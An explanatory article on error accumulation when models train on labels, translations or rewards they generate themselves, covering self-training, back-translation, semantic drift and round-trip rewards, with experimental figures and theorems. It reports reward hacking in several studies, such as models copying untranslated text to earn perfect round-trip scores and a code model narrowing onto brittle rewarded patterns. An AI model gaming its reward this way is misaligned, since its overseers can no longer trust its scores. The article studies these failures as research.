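# Error accumulation when models train on supervision they generate themselves

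## What does it mean for a model to supply its own supervision?

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have prepared. Someone labels a photograph of a heron "heron", a translator puts an English sentence into German, or a rater picks the better of two chatbot replies. Training then adjusts the model to bring its outputs closer to what those people supplied. Supervision is the part of the training data that determines which outputs count as good.

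Human supervision is slow and costs money, and a partly trained model can already produce something that looks like supervision, such as captions for the next million bird photographs. If engineers train the model on those captions, use the retrained model to write new ones, and train again, they have built a loop, meaning a procedure in which a model's outputs repeatedly become training data for that model or its successor.

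The captions will contain errors. A model that mistakes bitterns for herons will write "heron" under thousands of images of bitterns, and its successor will train on all of them. Sometimes the results get steadily worse, but the successor can also match or outperform the model that wrote the captions. Researchers have been studying which outcome to expect since the 1960s.

The simplest loop is self-training, which *Revisiting Self-Training for Neural Sequence Generation* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes. Engineers train a base model on seed data, a set of human-made or otherwise trusted examples. They then run the model on unlabelled inputs. Each answer it gives is a self-generated label, which much of the literature calls a "pseudo-label". They select some or all of these labels, train a new model on them and the seed data, and return to the labelling step. One pass of generating,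 selecting and training is a round.

The verifier is whatever selects the labels to train on. It can be a person, a program, another model or the same model. In the classic version, which *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) surveys, the verifier is only a threshold, and a label goes into the training set if the model assigned it with a large enough margin. This check is weak because the confidence comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

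In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) count a process as self-improvement if it runs repeatedly without people annotating or correcting as it goes. They explicitly allow teacher models, critics and automatic checkers, so two loops that both fit the definition can differ greatly in how much they take in from outside the model.

### Four loops

| Loop | Example | What is real | What the model generates | Where outside information can enter |
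|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-training | A model captions unlabelled bird photographs and trains on the captions | The inputs | The labels | Seed data in every round; new photographs |
| Back-translation | To improve English-to-German translation, a machine turns real German sentences into English, and the pairs become training data | The outputs (German) | The inputs (English) | Real German text in every round; the human translations behind the reverse system |
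| Self-generated instructions | A model writes the task "draft a polite complaint to a landlord" and then writes the complaint | A small seed set of human-written tasks | Both task and answer | The seed tasks; a person or program that filters the results |
| AI feedback | A model writes two replies to a question and picks the better one, and training favours the pick | Usually the question | The replies and the verdict | Written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI; human spot checks |

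In back-translation, the machine's errors are in the input. The English-to-German system sees some clumsy English and learns to answer it with German that a German speaker wrote. In self-training, the model's own outputs are the targets, so it learns to reproduce its errors. He et al. found it surprising that self-training helped translation at all, because it seemed to add no new information, whereas back-translation has real target sentences and a second translation model to draw on. Iterative back-translation runs the procedure in both directions, so that each system makes training data for the other.

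Many recent systems combine the loops. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies one called R-Zero, in which a "Questioner" writes questions and a "Solver" answers each of them several times. The system treats the most frequent answer as correct, so it generates the tasks, the answers and the grades itself.

### The loop that does nothing

Suppose a model trains on its own answers, with no verifier and no outside information. Given a certain blurry photograph, it answers "heron" with probability 0.7 and "bittern" with probability 0.3. A thousand sampled answers will include about 700 herons and 300 bitterns. The model that best fits this data answers "heron" with probability about 0.7, as the original model already did, whatever bird the photograph shows.

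He and colleagues put this in general form. Let p_old be the model that produced the labels and p_new the model in training. For each input x, training lowers the average of −log p_new(y | x) over answers y drawn from p_old. That average is lowest when p_new equals p_old, so if training starts from the old model, the gradient (the direction in which training would move the model's parameters) is zero. Every model, good or bad, is therefore a fixed point of this recipe, meaning that a further round leaves it unchanged.

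A loop that changes a model must therefore depart from the recipe somewhere. A verifier might discard some of the answers, or a seed example might correct the label. The engineers might keep only the most frequent answer, which turns 700 heron labels and 300 bittern labels into 1,000 heron labels and makes the model more certain whether or not it was right. A small sample can miss a rare answer altogether, so the next model has no example of it. Some of these departures help, some do harm, and several usually occur at once.

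### Improvement, plateau, drift and collapse

A model improves when its errors on a trusted test fall from round to round, and it plateaus when further rounds bring no measurable change. It drifts when it moves systematically away from what its designers wanted. In model collapse, it loses rare content first, then diversity and finally quality, though researchers disagree on the exact definition. The error rates below, in per cent, are invented to illustrate these patterns.

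| Outcome | Who or what is tested | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | All inputs | 20 | 17 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 |
| Plateau | All inputs | 20 | 17 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Drift | All inputs, marked by people | 20 | 18 | 19 | 22 | 26 | 31 |
| Drift (same run) | All inputs, marked by the model | 12 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Collapse | Common inputs | 15 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 27 | 58 |
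| Collapse (same run) | Rare inputs | 40 | 49 | 63 | 78 | 91 | 98 |

Improvement, plateau and drift produce nearly the same numbers after one round, so a good first round is poor evidence of how the fifth will turn out. Drift can also look like success to anyone who sees only the scores the model gives itself. A test made up mostly of common inputs would show little wrong with the collapsing model until round 4, by which time it has lost most of the rare cases.

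One run can go through several of these stages. The translation system that He and colleagues trained improved for three rounds, gaining about 3 BLEU points (a 0 to 100 score of word overlap with a reference translation), and then levelled off. When Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds on mathematics problems, accuracy on held-out questions peaked at round 4, stayed roughly level, and began to decline at round 9.

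Wrong labels are only one of the ways a loop can go bad, and training can also fail with a reliable outside verifier. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a model to write programs, with an automatic grader that marked each one right or wrong. The share of correct programs rose from 25% to 81% within 50 training steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. Those figures come from a single run, but the same rise and fall appeared in shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes. The labels weren't wrong, and Lin argues that continued training narrowed the model onto brittle patterns that had earned reward, at the expense of its broader ability to write code.

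### The old worry

The worry that a self-taught machine will reinforce its own mistakes is about as old as the method. Scudder (1965), in *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, analysed a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern in noise. With a teacher, the machine converges to the best possible detector. Scudder proved that when the machine learns from its own output instead, it no longer converges to that detector, but for this simple problem it performs almost as well in any practical case.

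Thirty years later, Yarowsky's *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (1995) showed that the method worked on language. One task was to sort 7,538 uses of the word "plant" into those that meant a living thing and those that meant a factory. The only seeds were two nearby words, "life" and "manufacturing", which labelled about 2% of the cases. A classifier trained on those cases picked up further clues ("animal" and "species" for one sense, "equipment" and "employee" for the other), labelled more cases, and trained again until the set of unlabelled cases stopped changing. Over twelve ambiguous words, the best version reached 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for a classifier trained on hand-made labels. The comparison slightly favours the self-trained classifier, because it also used the fact that a word tends to keep one sense throughout a document, and the other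 classifier did not.

Yarowsky found the process mostly self-correcting. A label stayed in the training set only while the classifier's confidence in it stayed above a threshold, so later evidence could remove an early mistake. But some strong, misleading clues became "entrenched", and Yarowsky tried to remove them by widening the context window and randomly shifting the threshold. Accuracy also depended heavily on the seeds. For the word "sake" (benefit or drink), two seed words gave 59.6% accuracy, worse than always guessing the more common sense (82.8%). Seeds from a dictionary definition gave 95.8%.

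*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) offers an influential explanation of how a training loop can correct itself. The task was to pick out the home pages of university courses from other web pages. Each page had two separate "views": the words on the page and the words in links pointing to it. Blum and Mitchell trained one classifier on each view, starting from 12 labelled pages, and let each add its most confident labels to a shared training set. After 30 rounds, the combined classifier's error was 5.0%, compared with 11.1% when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. The error of the classifier that used only links fell slightly, from 12.4% to 11.6%.

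By their theorem, this should work if, among pages of the same true class, the words on a page carry no information about the words in its links. Within each class, the link classifier's mistakes are then unrelated to the words on the page, so a learner that can cope with random noise can average them out, given a weak first guess and enough unlabelled data. If the two classifiers tend to get the same pages wrong, averaging does not remove the mistakes. Blum and Mitchell did not think that real web pages fully meet the condition, and their experiment covered one data set and one task.

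*Learning Dictionaries for Information Extraction by Multi-Level Bootstrapping* (Riloff and Jones, 1999) shows what happens when mistakes reinforce each other. The method grew lists of places, companies and weapons by finding phrases that tend to surround known members, adding whatever else those phrases surround, and repeating. In news reports on terrorism, the phrase "shot in" picked out towns but also parts of the body, so "head", "back" and "left side" joined the list of places. Each wrong entry then helped to choose the next phrase, so "a few bad entries can quickly infect the dictionary". Riloff and Jones slowed the damage by adding an outer loop that kept only the five best-supported entries per round and started again. Accuracy across the whole list of companies still fell from 78% after ten rounds to 46% after fifty, and only 9 of the 43 entries from the last ten rounds were right.

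Researchers came to call this semantic drift. Murphy and Curran's *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* describes it as extracted terms moving away in meaning from the original seeds. McIntosh and Curran's *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity* (2009) gives the example of a list of girls' names that turns into a list of flowers after Iris and Rose are added. In their test of an algorithm built to resist drift, precision across ten biomedical categories fell from 90.3% over the first 200 terms to 62.0% over terms 801 to 1,000.

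Work on neural networks uses another name, confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) defines it as overfitting to incorrect labels that the network predicted. Training on a wrong label raises the network's confidence in it, which makes the mistake harder to correct later. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, 4,000 of them with human labels, plain self-training left an error of 11.4%. Blending pairs of images and their labels during training, which makes the network less confident, cut that to 7.2%. With only 500 human labels, blending was not enough, and the error was 32.1%. At that level a training batch of 100 images contains about one human label, so Arazo and colleagues set a minimum number of human-labeled images for each batch.

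### Where people cannot label the work

In each of these experiments, a person could have supplied the right answer. Yarowsky had hand-made labels to test against, and a person can tell that "left side" is not a town. The loop saved labour, and the researchers could check its results afterwards.

The case that concerns AI oversight differs because people may be unable to judge the model's work. Yang and colleagues give two reasons for moving away from human supervision. The older one is that expert labels are scarce and expensive. The newer one is that once a model matches or exceeds people in some domain, their feedback may no longer carry enough information to improve it. A reviewer who cannot tell whether a long piece of code contains a subtle flaw cannot label it as safe or unsafe, even with more time. To continue training on such work, at least part of the supervision has to come from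 models, but people who cannot judge the work also cannot supply correct answers to check that supervision against.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, describes the resulting danger as a self-confirming loop. When the same model weights produce and evaluate the answers, errors in the two roles correlate, so the evaluation can miss mistakes in the answers. Detecting this requires a check outside the loop's own criteria, which a closed loop lacks. Whether such loops keep improving or degrade is, according to the review, the most contested empirical question in its field. Pessimists point to models that lost the rare parts of their data after repeated training on their own output. Optimists attribute such failures to engineering faults that designers can identify and fix, such as unbalanced data.

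## How far does repeated back-translation improve a translation system?

Machine translation is a good test of whether models improve or accumulate errors when they train on their own output, because researchers have trained translation systems this way for years and can score each round against human translations.

Engineers usually use back-translation because, for most languages, sentence pairs translated by people are scarce, while monolingual text (text in one language) is much easier to find. To improve an English-to-German system, they train a German-to-English system on the few pairs they have, then use it to translate monolingual German text into English, which gives them more pairs.

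### Why errors do less harm on the input side

Suppose the reverse system turns a German sentence t into an English sentence s with probability g(s | t), and t makes up a share p(t) of real German text. By Bayes' rule, the English-to-German model that best fits the resulting pairs is

f(t | s) ∝ p(t) × g(s | t)

The reverse system's errors affect only the factor g. They can lead the new model to choose the wrong German sentence, but p(t) is close to zero for ungrammatical German, so the new model will rarely produce any. The factor p(t) also comes from text that people wrote, so the loop includes information that the models did not generate. Forward translation, where the English-to-German system trains on its own German, has no such factor, and the best fit to its training data is the old model, including its mistakes.

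Human text on the output side keeps the German fluent, but the German can still be a wrong translation of the machine-made English. If the English carries almost no information about the German, the new model learns which German sentences are common and little about translation. If the reverse system makes the same mistake every time, the new model learns that mistake in the opposite direction. For example, if the reverse system always renders "Dienstag" (Tuesday) as "Monday", the new model learns to translate "Monday" as "Dienstag". If the reverse system tends to drop words such as "yesterday", the new model learns to add details that the source lacks.

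Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, compared the two arrangements on the same text. They gave 40,000 English and 40,000 Odia sentences to a language model with 3 billion parameters that had little ability in Odia, a language of eastern India. In the forward version, the model trained on its own translations for three rounds. In the backward version, its translations served as inputs and the original sentences as targets. On chrF++, a 0 to 100 score of character and word overlap, the model scored 7.2 for translation into Odia before this training, 0.5 after forward training, and 19.4 after back-translation without any human-translated pairs.

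After the three forward rounds, 99% of the outputs contained no Odia script, and most were in English. These outputs still scored between 30 and 42 points on XCOMET, a learned quality metric, against about 20 for the untrained model, because XCOMET does not check which language a translation is in. Judged by XCOMET alone, the three rounds would have looked like progress. Bathla and colleagues discarded the score as invalid.

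For Swahili, which the model knew better, forward training kept the output in the right language but left the model below its starting point on all eight measures. Forward translation can still help in other cases. In work by He and colleagues, a translation system improved when it trained on its own outputs, and Bathla and colleagues accept that a stronger or larger model might do better than theirs.

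### What each round adds

In *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation*, Hoang, Koehn and colleagues (2018) tested how good the reverse system has to be by stopping its training early. Their German-to-English system scored 29.6 BLEU when trained only on human-translated pairs. They then added an equal amount of news back-translated by one of three English-to-German systems. The weakest, trained on only 15% of the training data in a single pass, scored 10.6 BLEU and added nothing. A system that scored 21.0 added 1.5 points, and a fully trained one that scored 23.7 added 2.9. For English-to-German translation, the corresponding gains were 0.0, 1.5 and 2.2 points.

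The zero is more encouraging than it looks. Half of that system's training examples had very poor inputs, and its score did not fall.

If a better reverse system gives a better forward system, it makes sense to use each to improve the other. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train the reverse system on the human pairs.
2. Use it to translate monolingual target-language text into the source language.
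3. Train the forward system on the human pairs plus these new ones.
4. Use the forward system to translate monolingual source-language text, which makes new pairs for the reverse system.
5. Retrain the reverse system on the human pairs plus these, and go back to step 2.

The human pairs are seed data, and they enter training in every round.

With plentiful German–English data, one extra round of back-translation added 0.5 to 1.1 BLEU across six comparisons. The reverse system behind the German-to-English results had meanwhile improved from 23.7 to 27.9 BLEU, partly because it used a deeper network and combined eight saved copies of it. The repetition itself therefore probably accounts for less than the full gain.

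Hoang and colleagues ran more rounds with only 100,000 human pairs. The scores are in BLEU.

| Direction | Human pairs only | Back-translation | One more round | Two more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English | 16.7 | 22.1 | 22.5 | 22.6 |
| English to French | 18.0 | 21.5 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| Farsi to English | 21.7 | 22.1 | 22.7 | 22.6 |
| English to Farsi | 16.4 | 16.7 | 17.1 | 17.2 |

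For French, the first use of back-translation brought most of the improvement. For Farsi, all the gains were small, which Hoang and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of the language or to a mismatch between the human-translated pairs (news and technical talks) and the monolingual text (news only). Scores leveled off after two or three rounds, with the last round changing the score by 0.1 in every direction, up in two and down in two.

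In the same experiments, changing the system that produced the back-translations helped more than repeating the process. When Hoang and colleagues made the French–English back-translations with Moses, an older, phrase-based translation system, a single round reached 23.7, more than the neural system reached in three. Both results were below the 24.7 scored by a system trained without back-translation on a million human pairs, ten times as much human translation as the others had.

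### Where the loop settles

Every round included human-translated pairs, so these results cannot show how the loop would behave without them. *Do all Roads Lead to Rome?* (Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues, 2020) ran the same English–German loop without these pairs, starting from six very different translation systems, and compared the results.

Each run trained two new neural networks, one for each translation direction, for 60 iterations, with a million back-translated sentences per iteration. The starting system produced these translations at first, but its share fell steadily to zero over the first 30 iterations. After that, the two networks trained only on each other's translations of monolingual news. Some of the starting systems had been trained on human translations, but the loop used none.

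| Starting system | German to English, start | German to English, end | English to German, start | English to German, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based commercial software | 19.1 | 27.3 | 15.6 | 22.8 |
| Neural, all available pairs | 32.5 | 29.6 | 27.6 | 24.9 |
| Neural, 100,000 pairs | 15.2 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Statistical, all available pairs | 25.5 | 28.3 | 20.5 | 23.3 |
| Statistical, 100,000 pairs | 19.6 | 25.0 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
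| Unsupervised statistical, no pairs | 20.1 | 26.1 | 15.8 | 21.9 |

Repeated back-translation improved five of the six starting systems but made the strongest one worse in both translation directions. The average German-to-English score rose from 22.0 to 26.9, and the standard deviation across the six systems fell from 5.6 to 1.7.

The systems' translations also became more alike. Artetxe and colleagues measured this by scoring each system's output with another system's output as the reference. For German to English, the average similarity was 28.2 among the starting systems and 49.3 among the final ones. The final systems were much less similar to the systems they had started from, with an average of 30.7. Even the system that began with hand-written grammar rules ended up producing translations much like the others'.

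A loop can have many fixed points, and which one it reaches here seems to depend mostly on the procedure, meaning the network design, the monolingual text and the way the systems generate translations. In a straight-line fit to the six German-to-English results, an extra BLEU point at the start corresponds to about a quarter of a point more at the end, and a system starting at about 28.7 would neither gain nor lose. These estimates are rough because they rest on only six points. The starting system still had some effect, since the final systems ranged from 25.0 to 29.6.

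The final result also depended on more than the starting system's quality. The rule-based software began slightly below the unsupervised system and finished above it. Artetxe and colleagues suspect that a wide vocabulary and faithful content in the starting system help more than fluency. This would make sense, because the loop has millions of fluent sentences to learn from but can learn what the words mean only from the starting system.

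The fall from 32.5 to 29.6 occurred in new networks, not in the strong system itself. Those networks learned from the strong system only through its translations of monolingual text, and never saw the human pairs that had made it strong. Artetxe and colleagues call the result a "hard ceiling" and expect that mixing in real pairs would do better. Hoang and colleagues did keep the pairs, and no extra round lowered their score by more than 0.1 points. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but they suggest that repeated back-translation can lose some of a good system's quality if it drops the seed data.

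### Sampling or the most probable translation

The reverse system can generate its translations with beam search or sampling. Beam search keeps a few of the most probable partial sentences at each step and returns the most probable complete sentence it finds. Sampling draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, which gives more varied sentences and more mistakes.

In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), Edunov and colleagues found that sampled translations, or translations with added noise, trained better systems than beam search did. With only 80,000 human-translated sentence pairs, beam search worked better. The quality of the reverse system can explain both results. A competent reverse system has several good ways to translate a German sentence into English, but beam search gives the forward system only the most predictable one. A weak reverse system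 spreads its probability over many bad translations, which sampling then adds to the training data.

The 2026 experiments by Bathla and colleagues are consistent with beam search working better than sampling when human data is scarce. They had 1,000 human pairs and sampled at settings that favour probable words, but switching to beam search still raised the XCOMET score by 5 to 13 points for Odia and by 4 to 7 for Swahili. Only back-translation can use beam search with little harm, because the machine-made side is an input, and a repetitive input does less damage than a repetitive target.

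### Loops with no translated pairs

Unsupervised translation uses no human-translated pairs, even to train the starting system. It works from monolingual text in two languages and a rough initial guess about which words correspond. The unsupervised starting system in Artetxe and colleagues' table reached 26.1 BLEU, which is remarkable for a system that had never seen a translated sentence. But German and English are closely related, and both sides of the training text were news.

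Kim, Graça and Ney tested unsupervised translation under less favorable conditions in *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?* (2020). Across ten translation tasks, the methods did badly when the languages were dissimilar or when their training texts came from different domains. A system trained on 50,000 human-translated sentence pairs beat the best unsupervised one every time. In the same year, Marchisio, Duh and Koehn found that scores dropped quickly under domain mismatch, also dropped when the languages used different scripts, and were very poor for languages that actually lack data.

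In an idealised version of the loop, both systems sample their translations and training fits the data perfectly. English sentences can be paired with German ones in many ways that use each sentence exactly as often as it occurs in its own language. If both systems translate according to any one of these pairings, the training data they make for each other follows the same pairing, and the next round changes nothing. Correct translation is one of these fixed points. A translation that swaps Monday and Tuesday throughout is very nearly another, because the two words are about equally common. The systems would then produce fluent German and English and translate consistently with each other, but both would get the two days wrong.

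Choosing between tied translations requires other evidence. Monolingual text provides some, since "Easter Monday" is a common phrase in both languages and "Easter Tuesday" is not. This evidence is weaker when the languages are less similar, and it can mislead when the texts come from different domains. If all the English is parliamentary debate and all the German is about football, any pairing that matches all the English to all the German is wrong.

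Human-translated sentence pairs help much more, and a small number may be enough. For translation into Odia, back-translation reached an XCOMET score of 23.1 with no pairs, 57.7 with 100 pairs, and 66.3 with 1,000. A hundred sentences can't contain much Odia vocabulary. They may help by establishing the mapping between the languages, or just by teaching the model what the task is and which language to answer in. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

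The choice of monolingual text mattered even with 1,000 pairs. When Bathla and colleagues replaced text that matched their test with general web text, Odia-to-English translation scored 41.0 with one web source, below the 45.2 it scored without back-translation. The quality of the text seemed to matter at least as much as its subject. In every comparison between two collections, the cleaner one gave the better result, even on a test drawn from the other.

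A more elaborate loop can also make translations worse where plain back-translation improves them. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) compared methods on six languages and two sizes of NLLB, a translation model that covers about 200 languages. A single round of back-translation improved all twelve combinations. An unsupervised recipe that mixes round trips with two other training objectives helped some combinations and hurt others. With the smaller model, Bhojpuri fell from 43.1 to 39.8 on the chrF++ metric and Wolof from 20.7 to 19.9, while Friulian rose to the best score of any method. With the larger model, Friulian fell and Wolof reached the best score of any method.

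### Tests made of translations

Some of the reported gains depend on how the test sets were built. Translated text, which researchers call translationese, tends to be plainer than original text and keeps traces of the source language. In the German–English news tests behind the results above, journalists wrote some of the sentences in German and others in English, and human translators supplied the other side of each pair. So when a system translates the test from German to English, part of its input is German that was translated from English.

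Back-translation trains a system on a large amount of translated input. Several researchers noticed that the resulting BLEU gains appeared mainly on test sentences whose input was also translated, and suspected that back-translation was preparing systems for machine-like sentences rather than naturally written ones.

*On the Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (Edunov et al., 2020) used professional translators as judges. They preferred the back-translation systems on both natural and translated input, mostly because the output was more fluent. BLEU scores had not shown the improvement on natural input because the references there were themselves translations, and more natural English matched them less closely. BLEU is therefore an unreliable guide to where back-translation helps. Bathla and colleagues found a similar preference when they tested language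 models. Three annotators ranked translations of 110 sentences into Odia and into Sanskrit without knowing which system had produced them. All three ranked back-translation first for both languages, ahead of a model trained on ten times as many human-translated sentence pairs.

### The round trip as a reward

Back-translation uses the reverse system to make training pairs, but the reverse system can also check translations. One system translates an English sentence into German, the reverse system translates the German back, and the result is compared with the original. If the two match, the German presumably kept the meaning. Di He and colleagues introduced this method as dual learning in 2016. Their systems were also rewarded for output that a language model scored as plausible, and they had to be reasonably good to begin with. Hoang and colleagues experimented extensively with their own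 implementation but got no gains.

Reinforcement learning on language models has revived the idea. She, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *DuPO*, write the reward for a translation y of a sentence x as

r(x, y) ∝ exp(−λ · d(x, x̂))

where x̂ is the sentence that comes back, d measures how far it is from x, and λ sets how sharply the reward falls with that distance. For translation they used BLEU as the comparison. They applied it to a strong 7-billion-parameter translation model and tested all 756 directions among 28 languages. BLEU rose from 28.8 to 30.3, and COMET, another learned quality score, from 87.0 to 89.1. Human judges rated the trained model about level with GPT-4o on 14 directions, although they did not rate the model from before the training, so that comparison cannot confirm the gain.

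The reward is only as good as the reverse translation. She and her colleagues give the example of a correct German translation of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", which loses reward if the reverse step turns "schnelle" into "fast" instead of "quick". One of the examples they present as a success has the same problem. It compares two Chinese translations of a sentence about the decline of Greek learning in the West. One came back nearly word for word and scored 82. The other scored 16, which they take as a sign that its meaning had drifted. But its back-translation read "As understanding of the Greek language gradually fades" where the original had "As knowledge of Greek declined", and the rest was just as close, so the reward was measuring wording more than meaning.

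DuPO also applies the round trip to mathematics, where an answer such as 8 isn't enough to reconstruct the question. The method hides one number in the problem, gives the model its own proposed answer, and asks it to work out the hidden number. In one geometry problem, the model recovered the number 69% of the time when given the correct answer, 468, and never when given the wrong answers 108 and 312. Across four competition benchmarks, this training raised one 4-billion-parameter model's score from 67.9% to 74.4%. In a separate comparison, it performed about as well as training on the true answers.

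Much depended on which number was hidden. The researchers kept a question only if exactly one of the model's sampled answers led back to the hidden number, and without this filter average accuracy was 3.6 to 5.4 points lower. The filter makes accidental matches less likely but does not rule out systematic ones. A model that always adds one too many when solving the problem and subtracts one too many when working backwards will recover the hidden number from a wrong answer.

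In translation, the simplest form of this private code is to leave the text untranslated. A system that copies the English sentence as its "German" output can copy it back and earn a perfect score. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Translate by Translating*, saw this when they trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on round-trip BLEU alone. When they added a penalty for copying, the model switched to word-for-word translation, which is easy to reverse but reads badly. Its average score on English–Chinese tests (half BLEU, half XCOMET) fell from 31.2 before this training to 26.2.

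Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward from COMETkiwi, a quality estimator that compares a translation directly with its source and that its developers had trained on human ratings. With both rewards, plus penalties for copying and for mixing languages, the score rose to 56.3. When they removed the round trip and left the estimator as the only measure of quality, the score still reached 55.3. On a second test, with eight languages, the two versions differed by 0.3 points. Nearly all of the improvement was therefore available without the round trip, from an estimator that brought human supervision into the training loop.

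Attia and Fikri got better results with the round trip as the only reward. They scored it with chrF++, trained on English text alone, and improved on the starting model in all six languages at both model sizes. They also beat plain back-translation in seven of the twelve combinations of language and size. Their setup was very different, though. The starting model, NLLB, had already learned from large collections of human translations, and training penalized moving far from a recent copy of the model and lasted only two passes over 6,000 sentences. To check that the translations had not turned into nonsense, they measured the probability that a separate language model assigned to them. By this measure, fluency improved in five languages and fell very slightly in Bhojpuri.

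The gain seems to depend on how much the model already knows but doesn't yet use. The 25-point rise that Liu and colleagues report started from a raw model that had not learned to follow instructions, and the ordinary chat version of the same model scores 55.0 on that test without any of their training. Their method raised the score of Tower-Plus-9B, a specialist translation model, only from 58.7 to 58.9. They conclude that the method draws out knowledge from the model's original training and adds no new knowledge of a language. For English to Khmer, which the raw model could hardly translate, BLEU rose from 0.2 to 5.0, but most sentences were still unusable.

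## How can a model learn anything from its own mistaken labels?

Self-training raised a translation system's score by about 3 BLEU points. This gain is surprising because self-training, unlike back-translation, uses the model's own answers as targets. The model seems to have nothing new to learn from the correct answers, and training on the wrong ones ought to make it worse.

### A gradient of zero

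Let p_θ(y | x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y to input x. Training on a label y moves θ in the direction ∇ log p_θ(y | x), which makes that answer more likely. If the labels are random samples from the model itself, the average direction is

Σ_y p_θ(y | x) ∇ log p_θ(y | x) = Σ_y ∇ p_θ(y | x)

= ∇ Σ_y p_θ(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The first line uses ∇ log p = ∇p / p, and the second uses the fact that probabilities add up to 1. The gradients from all the labels, right and wrong, cancel out, so any systematic change must come from a departure from this idealized case.

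The identity describes an average over unlimited samples drawn with the model's current parameters. Real training uses finite batches and changes the parameters as it goes. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on its own answers, sampled without altering its probabilities. Its score on a test of following instructions fell at every practical learning rate. The researchers suggest that each batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model a little, and the remaining samples then come from an earlier version of it. The zero average rules out a consistent push at the start of training, but random differences between batches can still change the model.

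### Which departure helped the translator

He et al. tracked down the source of their gain by removing the likely causes one at a time. Their system had 100,000 human-translated English–German pairs and 3.8 million more English sentences to label. In each round, it trained first on only its own translations, then on the human pairs. For these tests, the first step started from the already trained system, where the gradient should be zero. The scores below are in BLEU, after one round.

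| How the first step worked | After own translations | After human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No self-training | – | 15.6 |
| Sampled translations, no dropout | 15.5 | 16.0 |
| Beam search, no dropout | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| Sampled translations, dropout | 16.1 | 17.0 |
| Beam search, dropout | 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Beam search, dropout, noisy inputs | 16.6 | 19.3 |

Sampling without dropout comes closest to the ideal case, where the gradient is zero, and it left the system almost unchanged. Beam search helped a little, and dropout helped more. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, but the whole network is active when it generates the labels. Training therefore adjusts a partial network to reproduce the full network's output, so the gradient is no longer zero.

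He and colleagues then damaged the inputs as well, by deleting, masking and shuffling some of the English words while keeping the translation of the undamaged sentence as the target. This barely changed the score after the first step (16.6 against 16.5) but added 1.8 points once the system had trained again on the human pairs in the seed data, which it had already trained on before.

Noise alone did not help. When He and colleagues damaged the English side of the 100,000 human pairs and kept the human translations as targets, the final score fell to 11.3. When they used the system's own translations of those sentences as targets instead, it was 16.0. They suggest that machine translations are simpler and so easier to learn from a damaged input. New sentences mattered more. Using 100,000 of them gave 16.6, and using all 3.8 million gave 19.3. After three rounds, the noisy version reached 21.4,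 slightly above the 20.5 from back-translation with the same amount of German text.

### How neighbours repair a label

To see why noise should make answers better, He and colleagues used a toy task, adding two whole numbers between 0 and 99. A small network learned from 250 sums and then labelled 4,000 more. The researchers measured how jagged its answers were by taking each sum together with its immediate neighbours (for 47 + 32, everything from 46 + 31 to 48 + 33) and computing the standard deviation of the nine answers. The network scored 9.1, while a perfect adder would score about 1.2 because neighbouring sums have nearly equal answers.

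One round of self-training with dropout lowered this figure to 8.2, and the average error fell from 7.6 to 6.2 after further training on the 250 true sums. When He and colleagues also shuffled the two numbers in the input, the first figure was 7.3 and the average error was 4.5.

Suppose the network answers 19 for 47 + 32 but gives answers close to 79 for nearby sums. With part of the network switched off, it cannot treat 47 + 32 very differently from 47 + 33, so training moves the wrong answer closer to its neighbours' answers and the error shrinks. This smoothing does harm if 47 + 32 is the one correct answer among wrong ones. He et al. found both cases in their maps of the network's errors and concluded that smoothing alone does not guarantee an improvement. For example, a network that answered 99 to every sum would be perfectly smooth but almost always wrong.

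Smoothing helped here because addition is smooth and the network's answers were far too jagged. The shuffling also added some human knowledge to the loop, since the researchers chose it knowing that 32 + 47 equals 47 + 32.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, formalised this idea in a theorem about classifiers. Two examples are neighbours if a small alteration of one, such as a slight crop of a photograph, can match a small alteration of the other. The theorem requires a property called expansion, which holds if adding all the same-class neighbours to any group of wrongly labelled examples from one true class produces a group several times the size of the original. If expansion holds and only a minority of labels are wrong, most of those neighbours have correct labels.

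Formally, let P_i(V) be the share of class i that falls in a set V, and let N(V) be the set of all neighbours of examples in V. Class i satisfies (a, c)-expansion if, for every V with P_i(V) ≤ a,

P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c · P_i(V), 1}

Wei and colleagues assume that fewer than a third of the labels in any class are wrong and that c is greater than 3 for sets up to that size. (In the bound below, c also cannot exceed 1 divided by the error rate of the worst class.) They also assume that the classes are well separated, so that a small alteration changes the true class of less than a share μ of examples. The new model, or student, trains to match the labels while also giving the same answer to altered versions of the same example. If it does this as well as possible,

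student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

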